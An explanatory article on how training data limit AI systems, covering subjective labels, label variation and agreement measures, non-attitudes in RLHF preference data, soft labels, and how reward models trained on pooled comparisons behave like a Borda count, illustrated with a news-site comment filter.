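# Limits of training data for AI systems: subjective labels, incomplete datasets and the handling of new insights

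## What does a model take from its training data?

Developers build most current AI systems by machine learning. They gather examples of a task, called training data, and a computer adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs agree with the examples, so developers don't have to write rules for every case. Spam filters, programs that read X-rays and the large language models behind chatbots are all built this way. The finished system depends on which examples people chose, how people or other models judged them, and when the collecting stopped. It can therefore go wrong because whole kinds of cases were missing, because the judgments were doubtful, or because the world has changed since.

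As a running example, suppose a news site wants a filter that hides abusive comments. Its developers collect 100,000 comments from 2024 and earlier. Three people, called labellers, read each comment and mark it "abusive" or "acceptable". The majority answer becomes the comment's label, the general term for the answer attached to an example. Such filters are common. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017 and which scores short texts for "toxicity". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times was among the publishers that used it. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026.

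### Average loss

An example is a pair: an input x, here the text of a comment, and its label y. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights. For the comment filter, f(x) is the probability that comment x is abusive. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between this output and the label into a single number, small when the two agree and large when they do not. Training is a search for parameters that make the average of these numbers low:

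L(f) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The quantity to be minimized is the average loss over the n training examples. The computer reduces it in small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of examples, works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

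The loss falls as the model agrees more closely with the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. For yes-or-no labels, ℓ is often the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. For example, two of the three labellers marked the comment "Nice work, genius" as abusive. A filter that gives abuse a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and a filter that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. These losses would be the same if the two labellers had misread a friendly joke.

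For similar comments, the model learns to predict the average of their labels. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives the standard result that for the squared loss, another common choice, the best possible prediction for an input is the mean of its labels. If abusive is coded as 1 and acceptable as 0, this mean is the share of such comments labelled abusive. The log loss has the same optimum. So if 70 out of 100 comments that the model cannot tell apart are labelled abusive, the loss is lowest when the filter outputs 0.7 for all of them.

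How often each kind of example appears also affects what a model learns. The average loss over all the comments is the sum of the average losses for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the examples. If 99,000 of the comments are in English and 1,000 are in Turkish, and the filter gets 4% of the English ones and half of the Turkish ones wrong, its overall error rate is 4.46%. Halving the Turkish errors would lower that rate by 0.25 percentage points. Cutting the English error rate from 4% to 3.7% would lower it slightly more, so when capacity is limited, minimizing the average loss favors using that capacity for English.

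A kind of comment that is absent from the data has a weight of zero in the average loss. If none of the 100,000 comments is in Swahili, a filter that hides every Swahili comment can have exactly the same average loss as one that lets them all through. What the filter does with Swahili then depends on its design, its starting parameters and whatever Swahili comments have in common with the comments in the data. It may handle Swahili well, but lowering the average loss does not require it to.

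The developers want the filter to work on future comments, but they cannot compute a loss on those. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the average loss over the training examples as a practical substitute that carries a risk of overfitting, in which the model fits accidents of the sample. If all eleven training comments that mention a particular football club happen to be abusive, the filter starts to treat the club's name as a sign of abuse. Something like this seems to have happened with Perspective. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues read this and later findings as signs that it relied on surface features such as the names of identities.

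### The stages of training a language model

Large language models also learn by lowering an average loss, but in several stages with different examples. Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The label is the token that the writer put there, so nobody has to judge anything. The first version of Apertus, a Swiss family of fully open models, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). People still shape such a collection by what they leave out. The Apertus team excluded sites whose owners had opted out of automated copying, along with restrictively licensed material and personal information. Other developers have removed text that Perspective flagged as toxic. Hartmann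 and colleagues point out that this filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English, which Perspective flags too readily. The collection also ends at some point. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with two models' continuations of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. Post-training covers the later stages that shape how a model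 behaves. Its methods include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but from demonstrations that pair prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as many mathematics problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers. The Apertus 1.5 team used all three methods.

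Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a loss function for a good answer to a worried person. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly recommends practice and sleep, while the other begins with sympathy and then suggests a single practice run. Preference data record a prompt, two or more responses, and a label for which response was judged better. That label is as open to dispute as the label "abusive". The judge can also be a model. Xu and colleagues describe how, for Apertus 1.5, a language model scored candidate answers against written criteria, and the team built its preference pairs from the scores. This saves a great deal of human reading, but the scores still depend on human judgment, through the criteria and the training of the model that applies them.

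A reward model turns these comparisons into a score for any response. It is usually a language model itself, trained to output a number r, and the standard way of fitting it ties the difference between two numbers to the chance that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give both responses the same chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives A a chance of about 73%. Training lowers the average log loss on the recorded choices, so the points above about labels, frequency and absent cases also apply to the reward model. Developers then let the main model write responses, score them with the reward model and adjust the main model's parameters to favour responses that score well. Some teams, including the one behind Apertus, instead use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the main model from the pairs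 without a separate reward model. Both methods carry the preferences of whoever compared the responses into the finished system. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limits of training on human feedback.

### Training data and test data

A model can reach a low average loss by memorising its examples. To detect this, developers train on one part of the data, the training set, and measure the average loss or the error rate on the rest, the test set. The news site might train on 90,000 comments and test on 10,000. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions under which the test result is a sound estimate of the error on new cases: the test data played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from the same population as the new cases, and there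 are enough of them.

Test data can easily lose its independence from the training data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If the model is meant for new patients, these count as 30 independent cases, and putting recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets will make the model look better than it is. The comment filter has the same problem if comments by a few prolific readers fall into both sets, because the filter can score better by recognising their style.

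The condition about the population causes more trouble, and splitting the data carefully doesn't fix it. A random tenth of the 100,000 comments has the same mix of languages as the rest, the same labellers with the same habits, and the same final date. A filter that is useless on Swahili can score very well because the test set contains no Swahili either, and a filter that has copied the labellers' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them.

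*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well publicly available hate-speech detectors perform on the usual academic test sets and on random samples of real tweets. The samples contained 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three labellers marked each tweet. Performance was measured by average precision, which reaches 100% when a detector ranks every hateful post above every other post. The detectors averaged 40% on the academic test sets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the fall occurred because only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful on average, and average precision tends to drop when hateful posts are rarer, even if the detector is no worse at distinguishing them from other posts. But the academic sets did not reflect how rare hateful posts are in real feeds, and Tonneau and colleagues found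 that they also emphasised different target groups from the ones that users actually attacked.

A skewed test set can also steer development in the wrong direction. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) offers a theory of how this happens in short-range rain forecasting, where the datasets contain too much rain. A model trained on such data would forecast too much rain, but it would look drier on an equally wet test set than in ordinary weather, so tuning it against that test set would add still more rain. The evaluation was more directly circular with Perspective, because researchers used its scores both as training labels and to grade the models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a model that had picked up Perspective's errors did well because of them.

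*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) collects safeguards from the literature, including splitting data by date. The news site could train on comments up to June 2024 and test on those from July onwards. This would give some idea of how quickly the filter becomes outdated, although the test would still only cover the language of 2024.

### Three limits of one dataset

The average loss depends on the labels, which comments are in the sum, and when both were finalized. The comment filter can fail because of a problem with any of these three, and each problem needs a different repair.

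A label records a person's judgment, made under particular instructions. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions to labellers required only one of these two conditions, so Jigsaw's filter, Perspective, learned a broader rule than the published one. Even careful instructions leave room for disagreement. The labellers for HateDay practised on detailed guidelines until their agreement reached a set level, and all three then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. They split on the other 6.6%, about nine times the share of tweets that were hateful (0.7%). Some split votes come from carelessness, while others reflect differences that each labeller could defend, which researchers call human label variation. A majority vote erases the distinction. Adding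 more comments judged by the same people under the same instructions would leave the filter with the same slant.

Some kinds of comment are missing from the training data altogether, so there is no label to dispute. Routine cleaning often removes them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, collected 467,660 comments from the accounts of six German political parties, then removed duplicates, comments in other languages and comments that consisted only of emoji or a single token, which left 277,902. Each step made sense for the study, but the remaining comments contain no examples of emoji-only abuse for training a filter. Context can also be missing. Perspective scored each text without the surrounding conversation or any indication of who was speaking to whom. Developers have to notice such gaps before they can fill them, and filling them requires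 collecting new data.

Language and policy also change after data collection ends, which researchers call drift. The site could have gathered the Swahili comments it missed in 2024, but it could not have gathered an insult that people coined in 2026. If the site decides in 2026 to allow harsh mockery of politicians, thousands of its old labels become wrong, even though the comments are the same and no labeller made a mistake. The obvious remedy is to retrain on fresh comments and labels. Jigsaw retrained Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues consider this justified given how slurs and coded language evolve, but Jigsaw did so without version numbers or a record of changes. When other researchers later rescored a widely used set of test prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

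## Why do people label the same example differently?

Two of the three labellers at the news site marked "Nice work, genius" as abusive, and the third marked it acceptable. She may have clicked the wrong button, taken the comment for a friendly joke, or noticed the sarcasm but thought it too mild to hide. The recorded vote is the same in each case. But a wrong click needs to be corrected, and if she took the comment for a joke, labellers may need to see the rest of the conversation. If she has a higher threshold for abuse, the developers have to decide whose threshold the filter should follow.

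### The comment, the task and the labeller

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 earlier works, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the labeller.

Some comments leave out information that a reader needs. A slur can be friendly between members of the group it once insulted, so a labeller who cannot see who wrote it has to guess. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls such comments ambiguous and contrasts them with "polyphonic" comments, whose meaning is clear but on which people hold different views. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", one of the paper's examples, but people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. Telling labellers who wrote the comment might settle how to label the slur, but it would not settle the disagreement about boomers.

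The wording of the task also matters. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which labellers judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Labellers were less willing to say that someone had broken the rule than to say that the forbidden features were present. Fleisig and colleagues infer that people consider the likely consequences of a label. If so, "Is this comment abusive?" and "Should the site hide this comment?" could produce different training data from the same labellers. Xu and Jurgens report that the answer format also has an effect, with fine-grained rating scales bringing out more variation than yes-or-no questions.

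Labellers have different moral values and life experiences. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Individual labellers can also be inconsistent in their own answers. Abercrombie and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that labellers gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. These causes can combine, because a vague instruction leaves more room for personal values and an ambiguous comment lets people interpret it through their own experience.

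### Mistakes and defensible differences

*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for defensible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Label errors, by contrast, come from causes such as lapses of attention. Plausible variation also occurs in questions that aren't matters of taste. Plank cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. She describes separating errors from variation as an open problem that researchers have largely overlooked.

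Labelling errors are hard to tell from real disagreement, partly because the same label can be an error under one set of instructions and a legitimate answer under another. Suppose a labeller marks "I hate boomers" as acceptable. If the site asked for her personal opinion, she can hardly be wrong unless she misread the comment. If it asked her to apply a rule that attacks on age groups count as abuse, she has made a mistake.

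In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) describe two approaches to labelling, descriptive and prescriptive. In the descriptive approach, developers encourage labellers to use their own judgment, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In the prescriptive approach, they ask every labeller to apply one rule, even if the labeller disagrees with it. A researcher studying what readers find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most developers choose neither approach, so their labels neither capture the range of opinion nor consistently follow one rule.

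### Measuring agreement

To find out how far instructions reduce disagreement, researchers need a measure of it. The simplest is the share of examples on which two labellers agree, but they would agree on some of these by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Suppose labellers A and B each read the same 100 comments:

| | B: abusive | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abusive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
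| A: acceptable | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them marks 30% of the comments as abusive. If they handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, both would say "abusive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of comments and both would say "acceptable" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement over chance:

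κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Röttger and colleagues compared instructions using Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups. They randomly divided 60 labellers into three groups of 20, and everyone marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Their agreement averaged 73.9%, with a kappa of only 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Its kappa was 0.15, and the posts that divided it did not differ systematically from those that divided the first group. People who had a definition but no detailed guidelines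 apparently fell back on their own views.

Detailed guidelines can therefore remove much of the variation, but somebody has to write them, every set has gaps, and the people whose views they exclude may have had no part in the drafting.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. Jigsaw's labellers could have agreed perfectly and still have trained Perspective on a broader rule than the one Jigsaw published. Kappa also doesn't show whether A and B disagreed on their 20 comments because of carelessness, missing context or different values. Röttger and colleagues warn that under descriptive instructions such a score can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the labellers or the dataset.

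Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose A and B still disagree on 20 comments, 10 in each direction, but now both say "abusive" on only 2 and "acceptable" on 78. They agree as often as before, but chance agreement rises to 0.79 and kappa drops to about 0.05. Comparing kappa between a dataset rich in abuse and a sample of ordinary comments is therefore risky.

### Answers without an opinion

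Kappa compares people with one another, on the assumption that each has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model.

In 1964 Converse reported that, on many policy issues, many people's answers to the same question at different times were almost uncorrelated. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People who have no opinion still give one, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A labeller who must score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" may also have no opinion and give a score anyway.

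People also build preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. In one case that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the same person scored its reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which thought came first.

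Labellers may also read the criterion differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Two labellers might care equally about the user who is panicking about a presentation and still choose different replies, because one was looking for advice and the other for comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that fitting a personalised reward model to each labeller would then treat a confusion about words as a difference in values. It is better to reword the question so that labellers read it the same way.

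To tell these cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a labeller answers consistently. Developers can show her the same item again later, reword an item without changing its meaning, swap the order of two responses, or compare her answers on different items that involve the same value. The researchers interpret a changed answer to a repeated item as a sign of a non-attitude, and a changed answer to a reworded item as a sign of a preference built on the spot. None of these checks would catch a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because her answers would be consistent.

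### The tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the checks on two existing datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants typed their own opening message, saw up to four replies and rated each with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

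In these data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same message, differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.

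Those shares are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only cases that had already failed the test. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but their criteria made that result very likely.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, according to their own values. A question about the weather marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. To get borderline cases, Li and colleagues aimed to take nearly two thirds of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

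Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs equivalent in meaning, yet a labeller's two ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. In the other four pairs, they considered one prompt clearly worse, but in 7.9% of comparisons the labeller rated it better than the other by more than 15 points.

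In their most striking example, one person rated a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But the averages across all labellers were 80 and 65. Many people may have seen a difference that the researchers did not, since only one of the prompts mentions ignoring alarms. A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability. The averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of labellers rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

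### Whom does filtering exclude?

Dropping people whose answers may contain no preference can change which prompts are labelled harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent labellers from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. On average, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did.

The 18.6% figure may combine two results. The underlying simulation repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt, took a majority vote with 50 as the threshold for harm, and compared the results with those from the full pool. In the detailed account, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of labellers, and another 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%. A comparison with a randomly chosen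 half would have helped, because a panel of five can easily flip a close verdict and PluriHarms has many of them.

"Consistent" also has a different meaning here from the one in the test with repeated greetings. For each labeller and each theme, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues computed a ratio:

inconsistency = variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same labeller's ratings

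The ratings within a theme belong to different prompts, which may deserve different scores. For example, one labeller might rate five prompts on self-harm, ranging from a question about prevention to a request for instructions, all near 90, while another rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. If their other ratings are equally spread out, the second labeller counts as less consistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully. The measure therefore favours people who judge by topic. This could also help to explain why the "consistent" labellers were harsher, since someone who considers a whole subject off limits will give it uniformly high ratings.

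Even a changed answer to an identical item doesn't prove that the labeller has no preference. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds noise to each person's scores, because placing a reply on a scale is harder than choosing between two. Matched repeats in PRISM had the same message, reply and model, but the rival replies on the screen could differ. A person might score a greeting at 100 beside gibberish and at 50 beside something warmer, and still prefer it to a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that having no preference and having a very unstable one can produce the same pattern. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a single score is an unreliable record of what a person prefers.

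Applied to PluriHarms, then, the filter would mainly exclude lenient judges. This would shift the dataset towards people who see more harm, without evidence that the excluded people lacked an opinion. The filter would not single out an obvious demographic group, since age, education, politics and the other recorded traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. Fleisig and colleagues see a similar danger in quality checks that treat agreement with the majority as a sign of good work. A labeller from the group that a comment targets may be the only one who recognises a coded insult, and such a check would treat her disagreement as carelessness.

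Fleisig and colleagues point to a gentler check, which is to include control items so clear-cut that no reasonable labeller could get them wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend two others, offering an "unsure" option and repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They still consider it an open question whether filtering or down-weighting the inconsistent answers produces a better reward model.

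### Language models as labellers

Labelling with a language model, as in the Apertus project, is often cheaper and spares people from reading abuse all day. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels from language models favour some groups' views over others. They used four English datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness that recorded who had supplied each human label. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Gemini 1.5 Flash) labelled the texts, each with three differently worded prompts, producing 75,223 labels.

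The models did not consistently agree more with any one group. They agreed somewhat more often with white labellers on offensiveness and politeness, and with non-white labellers on one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreement with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among people about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a person. The choice of model also affected agreement, as did the wording of the prompt to a lesser degree. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

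That conclusion rests on three models from 2024 and on broad categories such as white and non-white, which can hide differences within each group. Even if it holds more widely, the labels are still subjective. If six out of ten people find a comment toxic, a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" will disagree with at least four of them. A model can therefore agree equally often with men and women while overriding the minority within both groups. Each task had three prompts with the same meaning, but the choice of wording could change how often a model agreed with people, much as rewording changed the harm ratings in PluriHarms. If the news site replaced its three labellers with one model and one prompt, that model's threshold for abuse would apply to all 100,000 comments, and there would be no split votes to show which comments people disagree about.

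## What does a model learn when disagreement becomes one label or one score?

Suppose the news site had asked ten people whether "Nice work, genius" was abusive, and six had said yes. To train a filter, the site has to turn the ten votes into a target, a step called aggregation. The usual method, majority vote, labels the comment "abusive", the same label it gives a death threat that all ten people call abusive.

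### Majority vote and soft labels

With the majority label, the log loss on this comment is −ln q, where q is the filter's probability of abuse. The loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so the best prediction is certainty. If the site trains on all ten votes instead, the average loss is

−0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. Raising q to 0.99 would increase the loss from 0.67 to 1.85, because the four dissenting votes would add much more to it.

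Because the filter learns the average label of similar comments, adding labellers under majority vote makes it more confident, even though people disagree just as much. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a large group of similar comments abusive, and three randomly chosen labellers vote on each one. The majority will choose "abusive" for 64.8% of the comments, so the filter learns 0.65 instead of 0.60. With eleven labellers per comment it learns 0.75, and with 101 it learns 0.98.

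If the site hides every comment that scores above 0.5, the difference has no effect on this comment. It matters if the site sends comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human moderator, or automatically hides only those above 0.9.

A label that keeps the shares of votes, here 60% abusive and 40% acceptable, is a soft label. Training on soft labels needs no special software. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes drawing one label at random, in proportion to the votes, on each pass through the training data. If q is the filter's predicted probability of "abusive", the slope of the loss with respect to the filter's raw output is q − 1 when the draw is "abusive" and q when it is "acceptable". The average is 0.6 × (q − 1) + 0.4 × q = q − 0.6, which is the slope that the soft label gives.

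*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) illustrates the difference with examples from three datasets. Where people disagreed, models trained on soft labels reproduced the spread of their answers, while models trained on single labels put nearly all the probability on one answer.

Soft labels can also help a model predict the answer most people chose. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) used new human labels for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and separated the benefit of better majority labels from that of soft labels. Almost all the gain in accuracy came from the soft labels, and the results suggest that they help more when the images are more ambiguous. Softening every label by an arbitrary amount would not give the same benefit. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) compared human soft labels for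 photographs with artificial alternatives, and attributed the improvement to how well the human labels matched people's uncertainty.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 14 training methods, six datasets and six performance measures. Two simple methods did best across the measures: training on soft labels, and treating each vote as a separate training example. Their similar results make sense because both methods have the same best prediction for a given comment. They also beat the more elaborate approach of training models directly on new measures of how well a prediction matches a divided vote. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) found that training on variation in labels also made models fairer under certain configurations.

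A soft label still leaves out the reasons for the votes, just as a single vote does.

### Models of individual labellers

Soft labels also leave out who cast each vote, so they cannot show, for example, that the same four people might find sarcasm acceptable every time. To capture such patterns, researchers train models to predict the label a particular person would give. One design adds a separate output for each labeller to a shared text model. Another learns a list of numbers for each labeller, called an embedding, which the model combines with its representation of the text. Averaging the predictions for everyone on the panel produces a soft label again.

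Researchers developed these models mainly for hate speech and similar tasks, where labels vary with people's identities and beliefs. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a task where identity and beliefs seem to matter much less. Labellers decide how two neighbouring passages are related when no word such as "because" states the relation. In one example, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence mentions heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. One labeller thought he had lowered the window despite the rain, and another thought the passage described two things happening at once.

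Each item in the dataset had ten labels from crowdworkers. Yung and colleagues trained models to choose among either 5 broad relations or 17 finer ones. They measured how often each model predicted an individual's label. They also measured how far its probabilities were from the share of votes each relation received, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Labeller embeddings |
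|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels predicted correctly, 5 relations | 44% | 46% | 84% |
| Individual labels predicted correctly, 17 relations | 28% | 29% | 44% |
| Distance from the votes, 5 relations | 0.748 | 0.118 | 0.123 |
| Distance from the votes, 17 relations | 0.371 | 0.269 | 0.450 |

With five relations, giving the model each labeller's identity almost doubled its accuracy. With 17 relations, this still helped it predict individuals' labels, but its averaged predictions were further from the votes than those of the model trained on majority labels. The soft-label model predicted the overall split most reliably.

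A shortage of examples per person does not seem to explain the drop, because the model did about equally well on labellers with an average of 93 training items and those with an average of 540. It did much worse on people who often departed from the majority. Choosing from 17 relations, it predicted 25% of their labels correctly, compared with about 45% for the others. Some of these departures had no stable pattern to learn. Two labellers whom Yung and colleagues examined often chose "no relation" when a passage was hard, and the model could not predict when.

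Yung and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement in 300 labels that three people gave to the same 100 items. In 35% of cases the label matched at least one of the other two. Another 31% reflected real ambiguity, 15% came from overlooked cues or complicated sentences, 11% were errors the researchers could not justify, and 8% resulted from the design of the task. Three people are a small sample, but the breakdown shows why a model of a labeller may capture how that person copes with difficult sentences as well as their point of view.

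A more practical obstacle for the news site is that its filter has embeddings for the labellers but not for most readers, who have never labelled anything.

### One score for conflicting preferences

The same problem arises when reward models are trained on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns their scores into probabilities using P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If 60% of labellers prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores therefore preserve the split as long as there are only two responses, but they don't show whether 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, or whether everyone slightly prefers A and answers inconsistently. When reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards the highest score, the model can end up giving the response with 60% support almost every time.

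With three responses, the scores may not preserve the result of the vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion she had in mind. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that in this setting scores each response by its average win rate against the alternatives.

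Take the user who is panicking about a presentation, and three possible replies. Reply A gives brisk advice, B begins with sympathy and then gives advice, and C offers only sympathy. Suppose 60% of labellers want practical help and rank them A, B, C, while 40% want comfort and rank them B, C, A. Reply A then beats B with 60% of the votes and beats C with 60%. Everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are:

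- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

A wins both of its pairwise votes, yet B gets the highest score. The reason lies in the condition for the lowest loss. If labellers see every pair equally often, the slope of the loss with respect to r_A is zero when

σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) = 0.6 + 0.6

In other words, A's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins, and the same holds for B and C. Raising a response's score increases its predicted wins, so the response with the most wins in total must have the highest score. Solving the three equations gives scores of about 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C. The totals match, but the model gets every pair wrong:

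| | Actual share of labellers | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

More data from the same people would not help, because no three numbers on a single scale can reproduce these percentages.

B may well be the best reply, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% put A last. But the developers may not know that they have adopted this voting rule, and it has some awkward properties. Without C in the comparison, A would win by 60 to 40, so a reply that nobody ranks first changes the winner. A would also get the higher score if most of the comparisons were between A and B, because the condition above would no longer hold. Labellers can also gain by lying. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 0.4, and A would win.

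Pooled comparisons also omit the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes away one point of benefit from each of 80 such users and gives 20 points to each of 20 low-income users. The total gain is 320 points, but 80 of the 100 users prefer the answer that doesn't mention the grant. A reward model trained on their comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

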